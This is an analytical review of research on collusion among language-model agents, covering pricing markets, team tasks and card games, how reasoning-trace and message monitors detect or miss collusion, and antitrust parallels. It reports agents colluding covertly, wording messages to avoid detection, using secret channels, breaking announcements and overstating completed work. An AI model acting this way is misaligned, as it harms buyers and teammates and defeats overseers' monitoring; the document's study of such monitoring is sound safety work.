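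The warning produced the opposite error, because some agents began writing about complying with antitrust law even though six of the seven runs with the profit prompt still ended above the competitive price. These results are exploratory, since each cell had only seven runs and there was no implantation test, but they give little reason to trust either worried or reassuring sentences on their own.

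### Scoring plans with the messages left out

Agrawal and colleagues ran auctions in which some sellers could message each other. This let the researchers check how much of the sellers' intent was visible without the messages. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's reflection, plan for the round, short memory note and strategy notes, and scored them for coordination from 1 (little or none) to 4 (a great deal).

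The paper plots the average scores without listing them, but it describes how they compare. The competitive price was 90.

| Sellers' situation | Coordination in their plans | Average trade price (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not send messages | Present, but lower | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Could send messages | Higher | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) |
| Messages, with an overseer | Lower than without the overseer | 86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) |
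| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | Very high from the start | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) |
| Messages, with both | Higher than with the overseer alone | 96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) |

In a separate comparison of models, sellers running on GPT-4.1 coordinated more in their plans than sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average trade price was 91.44 for the GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 for the Claude sellers, and 89.37 for a mixed group.

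The judge's scores broadly rise and fall with prices, but this may overstate how well the plans predict prices, because the judge could see the prices. Sellers had instructions to include their asking price in the memory note, and the judge's instructions defined coordination partly as manipulating prices. A judge that gave higher scores to higher asks would produce much the same table. Removing the numbers from the text before scoring it would show how much of the relationship remains.

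Even with the messages left out, the judge was still reading about the conversation in at least some cases. One seller wrote in its strategy notes, "Messaging among sellers confirms a unified front and mutual commitment to high prices." The judge's scores therefore don't show what an overseer could learn from reasoning alone.

The sellers who exchanged no messages come closest to that test. Their plans still showed some coordination, but their asking prices were not above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. If the judge was right about their intent, it did buyers no lasting harm.

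Sellers planned their messages in a field that the judge didn't receive, and it contained some of the most revealing text. A GPT-4.1 seller that knew about the overseer planned to gauge the others' sentiment "without signaling collusion or price fixing". It then wished them luck and asked whether anyone was seeing strong interest from buyers. The message looks like small talk, and only the plan shows how carefully the seller chose its words. But a seller trying to obey the rules could have written the same plan.

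Agrawal and colleagues checked the judge by having it score 500 rounds ten times each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, which is very high, but it measures how consistent one model's scores are when its settings allow little randomness. They had no human ratings to compare the scores with, so the judge could be consistently wrong.

### Are faithful agents less collusive?

Lee and Park tried to measure faithfulness directly in a pricing market. For each of nine models, they drew one graph of what the agent claimed and another of what its behaviour showed.

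The stated graph came from the causal claims that Qwen-2.5 32B had extracted from the traces. A claim became a link if the agent made it in at least 5 of 300 rounds. The behavioural graph came from the prices. It had a link from the rival's price to the agent's price if adding the rival's past prices to the agent's own improved a forecast of the agent's next price. Economists call this relationship Granger causality. A second statistical method added links that this test can miss, such as effects within the same round.

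The comparison covered four quantities: the agent's own price, the rival's price, the agent's demand and its profit. Let J be the number of linked pairs that the graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either graph, and let φ be the share of the common links that point the same way. The faithfulness score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{3J + 2\varphi + 1}{6}$$

Suppose the stated graph links five pairs, the behavioural graph links four, and they share three, two of them with the same direction. Then J is 3/6, φ is 2/3, and C is about 0.64. The paper also describes rescaling C, but most of its published scores match C without it.

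The table below shows the results for two sellers. The corrected index replaces the paper's reference profits, which are too low. The paper's data support the correction, since the highest score in any single round, 1.161, corresponds to a profit of 0.337 per seller, exactly what two sellers earn at the joint-profit price. The last column compares stated and actual intent, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

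| Model | Index, published | Index, corrected | Faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
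| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and faithfulness (p = 0.43), but the averages in their table give +0.50. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 60, and 1 − (6 × 60)/(9 × 80) is 0.50. With only nine models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, but the sign matters to the argument. If anything, the more collusive models gave more faithful accounts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the big exception.

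With three sellers, the reported correlation is 0.25 (p = 0.083), but the scores behind it are inconsistent. The text puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 below the median of the open-source models on faithfulness, but the table shows it above the median, at 0.406 against 0.345. In one example run, all six of GPT-5's stated links matched its behaviour, which should give a score of 1, but the paper lists 0.682.

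### Can an overseer detect collusion by reading traces?

According to the paper's subtitle, monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. The experiment supports the milder claim in the paper's conclusion, that monitoring can't be the only safeguard.

A weak correlation between faithfulness and collusion means that an overseer shouldn't treat unfaithful reasoning as a sign of collusion. Reading reasoning traces should still help, because an agent that colludes and describes its reasons faithfully is the easiest kind to catch.

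Lee and Park partly concede this. They write that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone, but that no mismatch between the graphs would prompt the regulator to read it. A program that reads every trace would check the reasoning whether or not there was a mismatch.

Their results make cooperative language look like a promising marker of collusion. The Claude models stated cooperative intent and, on the published index, priced above the competitive level. The six open-source models never used the cooperative words on the list. Five of them earned less than competitive profits on the published index, and all six did on the corrected one. A monitor that flagged cooperative language would therefore have raised no false alarms about them.

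This evidence is weaker than it seems because those models were bad at pricing. Under one of the two prompts, Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost for most of the game. Fish and colleagues first tested five models as monopolists and used only GPT-4 because no other model found the best price. Lee and Park report no such test. The false-positive rate that matters is the one among capable agents that compete honestly, and a model that can't find a profitable price is a poor substitute for them. DeepSeek wrote about stable coordination at the competitive price, which suggests that this rate isn't zero.

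The paper also doesn't report how often each model used cooperative language, so we can't test the marker on the two most useful cases. GPT-5 was moderately collusive, but we don't know whether the word list would have flagged it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 0.49 on the corrected index when its prompt stressed long-run profit, and −0.32 when the prompt added that a lower price could attract customers. It would be good evidence for the marker if Haiku's cooperative language disappeared along with its profits, but if the language stayed the same, a monitor would have flagged a model that was competing hard.

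### A price rule that misses steady collusion

The intent gap column does not reliably fill in what the word counts leave out, because of how Lee and Park classified prices. The Claude models' low values mean that their words matched their prices under this classification. Lee and Park counted a price as cooperative if it was above the rival's last price by more than a small tolerance, competitive if it was below by more than the tolerance, and neutral otherwise.

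| Own price | Rival's last price | Label | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | Neutral | Full collusion |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | Neutral | Competition |
| 1.90 | 1.95 | Competitive | Both prices are near the joint-profit price |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | Cooperative | Both prices are far below the competitive price |

The rule depends only on the difference between the two prices, not their level. Two sellers that settle at the joint-profit price and stay there would count as neutral in every round, like two sellers that compete.

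A low gap can therefore mean something quite different from open cooperation. The gap is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each label occurs in the traces with how often it occurs in the prices. Suppose two sellers match each other in every round, so that all their prices are neutral, and a share *c* of their traces is not neutral. The gap is then

$$D = h\!\left(\frac{c}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}h(c), \qquad h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

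For Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap of 0.096, *c* is about 0.18. In that case, at most 18% of its traces could have been cooperative, and the rest would have been neutral text written by a seller holding a collusive price. Its profits were high and steady enough to make frequent matching plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many rounds counted as neutral.

The measure also does not account for timing. An agent that wrote about cooperation in the first 150 rounds and raised its price above its rival's only in the last 150 would have a gap of zero if the totals matched. A better test would compare each price with the competitive and joint-profit levels, and check whether cooperative language in one round predicts higher prices in the next.

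An overseer who controls the agents can test their reasoning as well as read it. One possible test is to remove a suspicious passage from an agent's notes and run the round again to see whether the price changes. Fish and colleagues did the reverse, adding passages instead of removing them. Lee and Park suggest showing the agent hypothetical moves by its rival and checking whether it responds as its reasoning implies. They warn that this takes more computing and may fail if the agent recognises the test.

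## When messages and actions disagree

An agent's messages, like its private reasoning, can be a poor guide to what it does. Two agents may plan a scheme and never carry it out, or gain at others' expense while writing only about routine work. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion. In direct collusion, both the messages and the actions are collusive. In attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", only the messages are collusive, and in hidden collusion, only the actions are.

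In an invented team of four software agents, A and B share a private channel, and C and D do not:

| | C and D lose out | C and D don't lose out |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious messages** | Direct: A writes to B, "Tell C the login bug is easy, and we'll split the good tickets." C believes it and takes the login bug. | Attempted: A writes the same message, but C checks the ticket and picks a better one. |
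| **Clean messages** | Hidden: A and B write only about skills and hours, but pick tickets that help each other and hold up C and D. | None: All four share out the tickets by skill. |

An overseer who only reads messages will flag agents that discuss colluding, whether or not they succeed, but will miss agents that collude without discussing it. Measuring only results will catch this hidden collusion but miss the failed attempts.

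Markets produce similar mismatches. In the auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers that could message each other earned less in total than sellers that couldn't. This looks like an unsuccessful attempt at collusion, but it might have succeeded in a longer auction. The asking prices of the sellers that could message moved closer together, and towards the end these sellers were profiting from more of their high asks.

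Prices can also stay high when nobody writes anything suspicious, as they did in Fish and colleagues' market without messages. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes pricing agents that tried to set a high price for rivals to respond to, using the price itself as an invitation. Text can also carry a meaning that a reader doesn't see, so messages that look innocent don't rule out a deal.

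### Measuring what a team did

Nakamura and colleagues study teams that are supposed to cooperate, so they have no market price to compare with a competitive one. Their three tasks are sharing out software tickets, scheduling hospital patients and supplies, and arranging meetings. In the ticket task, each agent claims one ticket or skips. The team earns points for each completed ticket, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for the agents' costs and each duplicate claim.

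An agent's cost is lower when its skills fit the ticket. In one published log, a one-hour ticket needs skills in two areas. One agent has skills of 0.87 and 0.71 in those areas, and its cost is 1.12. A second agent has a skill of 0.94 in one area and apparently none in the other, and its cost is 1.75. The second agent suggests that the first take the ticket, which is good advice for the team.

Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best available one. Overall regret compares the team's score with the best and worst possible scores. If the best is 32, the worst is 12 and the team gets 26, overall regret is (32 − 26)/(32 − 12) = 0.3. The regret of a single agent *i* is

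$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

where r_i is the reward credited to the agent, x_i is its choice, x_i′ is any choice it could have made, and x_{-i} stands for everyone else's choices, which stay fixed. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Here is an example for the invented team:

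| Agent | Reward | Best it could have had | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A and B have an average regret of 0.5, and C and D have an average regret of 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. Most of this advantage comes from C, which took a poor ticket while a much better one was available.

Coalition advantage is better at detecting outsiders who chose badly, perhaps because someone misled them, than outsiders who had no good choice left. Suppose A and B claim the two best tickets, and C and D take the best of what is left. If the penalty for a duplicate claim outweighs the gain from a better ticket, C and D could not have improved on their choices. All four then have zero regret, so the coalition advantage is also zero, even though A and B got the best work.

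### A private channel for two agents

Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent's goal as a mixture of what the team wants, F_n, and what the coalition wants, F_c:

$$F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)F_n + \lambda F_c$$

λ describes how strongly an agent's instructions or behaviour favour the coalition, though language models don't calculate it. Suppose one way of sharing out the tickets is worth 32 to the team and 14 to the coalition, and another is worth 28 and 20. An agent with λ = 0 prefers the first. An agent prefers the second when 6λ is greater than 4(1 − λ), or when λ is above 0.4.

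Collusion is unprompted when agents favour a coalition that their instructions give no weight to. The ticket task was run with 19 models to look for this behaviour. In the control runs, all agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, which the instructions presented no differently from the public one. In the prompted runs, the instructions also told those two to maximise their joint reward. A model judge scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

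| Change from the control runs | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models with a judge score at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Correlation between the two changes | −0.243 | −0.143 |

The published sample messages come from a school version of the task. In the unprompted message, an agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills, suggests jobs for its partner and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" In the prompted message, an agent proposes to "keep nudging the others about posters" so the pair can avoid the heavy work.

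Nakamura and colleagues conclude in their main text that a private channel alone produces more hidden collusion, while instructions to collude produce more direct collusion. Suspicious messages also don't seem to predict selfish actions, given the weak negative correlations between the two.

### Chance, noise and the case for hidden collusion

The comparison between 57.89% and 10.53% is uneven because the thresholds differ. The first is the share of models with any increase in coalition advantage, while the second is the share whose judge score rose by at least a full point. The judge score rose by 0.51 on average across the models, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten models had some increase in judge score. With a threshold of zero for both measures, more models would show an effect of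 the private channel on their messages than on their actions.

Eleven increases out of 19 are also weak evidence that the channel affected actions at all. If it had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about 32% of the time. They produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instructions to collude is unlikely to be chance.

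The significance tests in the paper's appendix lead to the same conclusion. The researchers compared control and unprompted runs that used the same ten random starting conditions, or seeds:

| Average change across 19 models | Estimate | 95% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.00002 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 | 0.25 |

The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted, which contradicts the main text, where it is described as hidden. The tests support the appendix over the main text, but even "attempted" may be too strong. Honest planning can also score above zero, so two agents doing a little more of it could raise the average by half a point.

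The weak correlations are even harder to interpret because the measure of actions is noisy. Nakamura and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 seeds and reported an average rise in advantage of 2.18, with an effect size of 0.29. The difference between paired runs therefore had a standard deviation of about 7.5. At that level of variation, an average over ten seeds would have a standard error of about 2.4, or perhaps 1.7 if the two runs per seed in the main experiment were independent. The 19 models' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.9, judging by the confidence interval. If other models' runs vary as much as GPT-4.1-mini's, chance could account for most of the differences between models in the unprompted condition.

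When a measure is mostly noise, its correlations will be close to zero even if suspicious messages do predict selfish actions. The researchers report both correlations as exploratory, with intervals from −0.63 to 0.24 for unprompted runs and −0.56 to 0.33 for prompted ones. The correlations also compare models rather than conversations. A model with a low average judge score can still make its most selfish choices after its few suspicious conversations, and an overseer of a single team would want to know about that pattern.

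GPT-4.1-mini is the best candidate for hidden collusion. Over the 50 seeds, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30) but its judge score by only 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.26), so an alarm that required a full-point rise would rarely have gone off. But the researchers chose this model because its advantage had been high in the first ten seeds, and they appear to have included those seeds in the 50. They call the result exploratory, and the 40 new seeds alone would be a fairer test.

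Even a solid increase would not show that secrecy caused it. Two agents with a private channel can exchange more messages than the rest of the team, and the extra planning could improve their choices without their intending to harm the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. A further control could be to give the two agents an extra channel that everyone else can read. If their advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not explain the increase.

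### Why plans fail

Attempted collusion is easier to find when the agents have instructions to collude. Coalitions running on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little from their plans. To check whether other agents had claimed the good tickets first, the researchers let the coalitions choose first, but this made little difference. Better tickets were available, and the coalitions didn't take them.

With the same model, a plain instruction to maximise the coalition's joint reward increased the coalition's advantage more than instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation. A judge looking for manipulation would probably have given its highest scores to the teams that colluded less effectively.

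The researchers also gave coalitions three ways of persuading other agents: presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, and offering favours in return. Across three models and three communication networks, the coalition's average regret was lower with persuasion than without it in only 13 of 27 comparisons, although the researchers report that persuasion generally lowered regret. In the worst case, regret rose to 2.77 times its level without persuasion because both colluders went for the same task. Each average comes from five seeds, so the individual comparisons are unreliable, but together they give little reason to treat manipulative messages as a sign of successful collusion.

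Power mattered more in the hospital task. The provisioner agent controls supplies that every department needs. Coalitions that included it and tried to stay covert had regrets of about 0.02 to 0.08, while covert coalitions of ordinary departments had regrets of 0.2 to 0.32 because they had few ways to help themselves. An overseer who finds a failed plan should ask why it failed, since the same agents might succeed with wider permissions.

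The covert coalitions with the provisioner also left overall regret at the level of an honest team, though they usually gained an advantage over the agents outside the coalition. A manager who checked only the team's total score would have seen nothing wrong. Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on whether the overseer measures harm to the whole team or to the members outside the coalition.

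A plan may also fail because language models often don't do what they say, even when nobody is colluding. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public announcements to nine models in one-shot games and then let each model choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the researchers wrote the announcements, the models may have been less likely to keep them than promises of their own.

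In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents make their own announcements in repeated games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, and others did not. An overseer who measures how often a model keeps its word in one task therefore can't assume the same rate for a promise to collude in another.

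Agents sometimes misdescribe their own actions. In a game reported in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while the other player cooperated. In another trial, it described mutual defection as cooperation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent lacks the means to keep, and cites studies in which agents claimed to have completed more work than they had. A mismatch between messages and actions therefore isn't evidence of collusion by itself, and it doesn't show that a colluding agent reconsidered.

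### Terse and wordy models

Nakamura and colleagues read the logs and found that models wrote in very different styles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose judge score did not change when two agents had a private channel, was terse. In one log, each agent proposed a ticket and gave a brief reason, such as low cost and a good skill match. The agents then confirmed that they had all chosen different tickets.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose judge score rose, wrote wordier, less direct messages. Its agents listed their skills, hours and costs, offered alternatives, suggested tickets for each other and waited for replies before deciding. These messages did the same job more elaborately, but gave the judge more text that could be mistaken for coordination. The researchers say it is still unclear which features of the writing make communication efficient without making it collusive.

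Comparing each model with its own control runs removes only some of the effect of style. A wordy model may use a private channel for much more planning than a terse one, so its score can rise further even if neither has done anything wrong. An overseer who sets one alarm threshold for teams running on different models may therefore flag the wordy ones. One way to check would be to rewrite the terse messages in the wordy style, keep every choice the same, and have the judge score them again.

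### Private channels and requests for secrecy

Use of a private channel is a weak warning sign in the unprompted runs, because the experimenters had provided the channel and agents that used it were only using the tools they had. It is a stronger sign when agents set up a channel that nobody authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a real incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face on an unsanctioned message board.

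Accepting an offer of a private channel is weak evidence of collusion too. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a private channel and told them it was secret and unfair to other players. Ten accepted every time, but those ten also accepted at least 95% of offers of fair tools open to everyone, so many of their acceptances may reflect a general willingness to use any tool they are offered.

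Refusal was just as sensitive to wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that described the channel as unfair. When the offer left out the hostile language but still promised private, exclusive access, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58% of the time. An agent's refusal of one offer is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to the same channel described differently.

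Zeng and Rudzicz also recorded what agents wrote to each other over a private channel in the card game Liar's Bar. Players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Two allied players, running on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, could use the channel from game 20. Their challenge rate then fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8. In runs without the channel, the same two models' challenge rate stayed at about 96%.

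A search of 1,869 of the private messages found a promise not to challenge in 73.7% and a word connected with secrecy in 45.3%. The promises fit the change in play, so this is a clear case of direct collusion. But it is a poor test of whether these word patterns are reliable signs of collusion. Every message came from an allied player, so there were no honest private conversations in which to measure false alarms, and both patterns appeared in every game, so there were no allied games without promises for comparison.

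The secrecy words are less informative than the promises. The game called the tool a secret communication channel, so a player that wrote "Here's my secret message to Mike" may only have been repeating the tool's name, as Zeng and Rudzicz themselves point out. And more than half of the messages contained no secrecy word, even though the players knew the channel was secret.

In other runs, the allied players received shared written hints not to challenge each other, instead of a private channel for making a pact. Their challenge rate fell from 85.0% to 49.5%, and their average score rose from 11.9 to 21.9. A monitor would have had to read the hints or watch the play to find this collusion.

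Reading private messages can still be useful. In teams instructed to collude, Nakamura and colleagues used a language model to monitor the private channel and post anything suspicious on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, this cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 (p = 0.014). But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement between agents about which tasks to claim or leave for each other, whatever its effect on the rest of the team. Two honest agents who privately agreed to avoid duplicating work could set it off. The test included only teams instructed to collude, so it didn't measure the false-positive rate.

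An explicit request to hide something is a more specific signal than the word "secret", but it can also have an innocent explanation. Customers who accused US mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages relied heavily on emails from a T-Mobile manager. *Collusion Course* recounts that he told a colleague his own company's price rise was "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". He later asked for the emails to be deleted.

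eDiscovery Law's *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litig* (2014) reports that the trial court declined to penalise the company for deleting one email, even though an employee had deleted it deliberately to hide its contents. Nothing in the record showed that the email's author was in a position to know about collusion between the companies or take part in it. Posner (2015), in *Aircraft Check Services Compan, et al v. Verizon Wireless, et al*, says the companies won the case after three years of evidence-gathering. The appeals court read the manager's remark in the email as a reference to lawful tacit collusion. Courthouse News reports that the court saw nothing unusual in someone regretting an intemperate email and asking the recipient to delete it.

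The trial court's question is also useful to ask about software agents. A request for secrecy is much more suspicious when an agent that sets prices sends it to a rival that also sets them than when it comes from an agent that could neither make a deal nor carry one out.

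## Legitimate messages that contain the same words

Honest agents also name future prices, divide territory and promise to stick to a plan. The table gives five situations in which they might do so, each with an invented message and the facts an overseer would need to check.

| Situation | Message | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared change in costs or demand | "Crude is up again. Nobody can stay at 1.70 past Friday." | How much costs rose, and what the competitive price is now |
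| Bargaining between buyer and seller | "I can hold 640 a tonne until June if you take 500 tonnes." | Whether the two compete for the same customers |
| Assigned joint task | "I'll do the hospitals, you do the schools, and we keep off each other's lists." | Whether one owner gave both of them the work |
| Past or aggregate figures | "The region sold 41,000 litres last week, down 3%." | Whether the figures identify single sellers, and whether anyone discusses what to do next |
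| Copies of one model | Two agents each write, "Priority: keep prices stable and avoid a race to the bottom." | Whether copies that have no contact write the same thing |

An overseer has to find most of these facts outside the message, in cost records, contracts, instructions and logs. Some of them are also less conclusive than they seem.

### When costs or demand change

When costs rise, the overseer has to work out how much prices would have risen without a deal. The laboratory market in Freitag, Roux and Thöni's *Communication and Market Sharing* is simple enough to show the calculation. Three sellers each choose how much to supply, each unit costs c to make, and the price is 74 minus the total quantity Q.

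One more unit earns a seller the margin, 74 − Q − c, but lowers the price of the q units it already sells by 1 each. It therefore stops expanding when 74 − Q − c = q. With three identical sellers, Q = 3q, so each supplies (74 − c)/4. A single owner of all three would supply (74 − c)/2 in total. The competitive and joint-profit prices are

$$p^N = \frac{74+3c}{4} \qquad\qquad p^M = \frac{74+c}{2}$$

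At a cost of 2, the competitive price is 20 and the cartel price is 38. If the cost rises to 6, competing sellers would raise their price by 3, to 23, and a cartel would raise its price by only 2, to 40. A small price rise after a cost increase therefore doesn't show that the sellers are competing. The overseer has to compare the price itself with the competitive price.

A fall in demand has a different effect. If the 74 in the formula falls to 62, the competitive price drops from 20 to 17 and total output from 54 to 45. Sellers who complain of weak demand and then cut output by a sixth are doing what competitors would do. But if the price stays at 20, weak demand doesn't explain that price.

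### Bargaining and shared work

A buyer and a seller have to discuss future prices, and conditions such as "if you take 500 tonnes" are a normal part of that. The model judge in Mazur's auctions misclassified such bargaining as collusion.

Checking whether the two firms compete would prevent most such errors, but some firms both supply a rival and compete with it. Suppose a refiner sells fuel to an independent station and runs its own station across the road. The refiner writes to the independent station, "You can have it at 1.40 if you stay at 1.80 at the pump." The two can legitimately negotiate the wholesale price of 1.40, but they compete for customers at the pump, and the message makes the wholesale price depend on the pump price. The overseer therefore has to know which price a message is about, as well as who is writing.

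Agents that share a task have to divide it, and they use the same language as a cartel dividing a market. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, each seller had a home market. One seller proposed in a chat "everyone in his own market 36", and the others agreed. Three branches of one company could send the same message to plan their deliveries, but here it was a proposal for a cartel in which each seller would have a monopoly at home.

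Agents with a common owner may still be colluding, since two members of a team can collude against the rest, as in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. The owner could help by recording each assignment before the agents start talking. The overseer could then ignore messages that match the record and read those in which agents divide something nobody asked them to divide.

### The same phrase from copies of one model

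Because they have the same training, two copies of a language model can write the same unusual sentence without communicating. If two human managers at rival firms did so, they would probably have been in touch or have copied it from the same place.

An overseer can measure how often agents' wording matches without collusion by running copies of the agents that have no contact. Suppose each copy writes "keep prices stable" in 30% of rounds. If two agents choose their words independently, both will write the phrase in 9% of rounds (0.3 × 0.3). Finding it in both agents' notes in 10% of rounds would be close to chance, but 25% would need an explanation. Collusion is not the only possible one, because rivals in one market see the same events, and a sudden price cut may prompt both to write about stability at once. The isolated copies should therefore read the same market data as the agents under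 suspicion.

If the agents' wording matches no more often than that of isolated copies, the match is no reason to suspect contact. Customers may still be paying too much, as in Fish and colleagues' market, where the agents exchanged no messages. Rival firms may also have bought their agents from one supplier that put the phrase in both sets of instructions. The overseer should then look at what the supplier intended.

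### Past figures and future plans

Companies exchange sales figures through trade associations and market reports, often for ordinary planning. According to Freitag and colleagues, the European Commission accepts such exchanges as long as nobody can identify individual firms from the data. It has objected to exchanges of individual firms' figures, such as one among sellers of farm tractors in the UK.

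In 1964, the economist George Stigler gave the main argument for worrying about individual sellers' figures. A cartel has to know who cheated before it can punish them, and it can't learn that from total sales. But Byford and Gans have argued that knowing who cheated can also weaken a cartel. In Freitag and colleagues' market, each seller earns 1,296 per period if all three keep to their home markets and 972 if all compete everywhere. If one seller invades a rival's home market and that rival retaliates only in the invader's, both earn 1,152. Targeted punishment spares the third seller, but the invader loses only 144 per period, compared with 324 if all compete everywhere.

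The experiment tested both kinds of information on 300 people in groups of three. For the first five periods, each seller had its home market to itself, and then all three markets opened to everyone. Some groups saw how much each rival had sold in each market, while others saw only their own sales and the total. Some groups also had three minutes to chat, once, after period 10. The average prices in periods 11 to 20 were:

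| | Totals only | Each seller's sales |
|---|---|---|
| **No chat** | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| **Chat** | 33.8 | 34.1 |

The chat raised prices most of the way from the competitive price of 20 to 38, the price that maximizes joint profit (p < 0.001 with either kind of data). Individual figures raised prices by 1.9 without a chat, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and by almost nothing with one. Their effect without a chat was significant in a version with four markets (p = 0.029) and borderline when the two versions were combined (p = 0.059).

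The effect looks larger in profits. In a regression on all versions of the game, individual figures raised a seller's profit by 126 per period and the chat raised it by 371, compared with groups that had only totals and no chat. Verifiable individual figures therefore raised profits about a third as much as three minutes of chat, so an overseer shouldn't treat them as harmless.

Earlier experiments that Freitag and colleagues review found different effects of giving sellers information about their rivals. Huck and colleagues found in 2000 that figures for individual sellers made markets more competitive. One explanation is that sellers copy the most profitable rival, which tends to be the one that supplies the most. Davis and Holt found in 1998 that prices were higher when sales data helped sellers infer one another's secret discounts.

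People in the experiment could write whatever they liked, rather than only state their intentions, and the researchers had two assistants code the messages. Most of the talk was about what to do next. Prices rose only slightly in the 32% of groups that reached no agreement, but rose a great deal in groups that agreed to stay at home or to limit output. The sellers who failed to agree may have been unwilling to collude anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table. It still fits the finding from other human markets that an accepted proposal is the best marker of collusion. Threats were rare, and the two assistants hardly agreed on what counted as one (kappa 0.17).

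The effect of the data would be hard to detect from outside because, under the pricing formula, a rise in costs from 2 to about 7 would also bring the competitive price to 23.7. An overseer who didn't know the sellers' costs could mistake either cause for the other. Costs would have to rise tenfold, to about 20, to explain the price of 33.8 that followed a chat.

A report of last week's regional total is therefore poor evidence of collusion. "You sold 40 in my market last week" also contains only a past figure, but it deserves more attention because it identifies a seller and implies that the seller should have stayed away.

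### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Real companies talk to investors in public, where their rivals can listen. Most large listed companies hold quarterly earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. An airline's investors reasonably want to know whether it plans to add seats, since too many seats push fares down, and its rivals want to know for the same reason.

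US airlines use the phrase "capacity discipline" to mean restraint in adding seats. ProMarket reports that it came up in 54% of the calls held since the end of 2002 by the country's legacy airlines, older carriers such as American, Delta and United. Some remarks went further. *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications* (Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu, 2026) quotes a Delta vice president who told investors in April 2008 that "Delta can't do it alone" and suggested that the industry cut its capacity by 10%.

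Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether airlines' talk of capacity discipline preceded cuts in seats. According to Azevedo and colleagues, the three researchers collected 503 transcripts from 11 airlines for 2002 to 2016, searched them for keywords and read them. They coded a transcript as positive only if all three agreed, and about a third qualified. They then compared the number of seats on routes where every legacy airline had recently discussed capacity discipline with the number on other routes and at other times.

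When all the legacy airlines on a route had discussed it, they offered about 2% fewer seats in the next quarter. On a route with 10,000 seats a month, that is 200 seats, or roughly one flight. The 2% fall is still more than half of the average variation from one quarter to the next. Earlier versions of the study reported smaller falls, of 1.13% to 1.45% in a 2018 draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry*, and 1.79% in a discussion paper. Every version found a fall, but its exact size probably depends on choices in the analysis.

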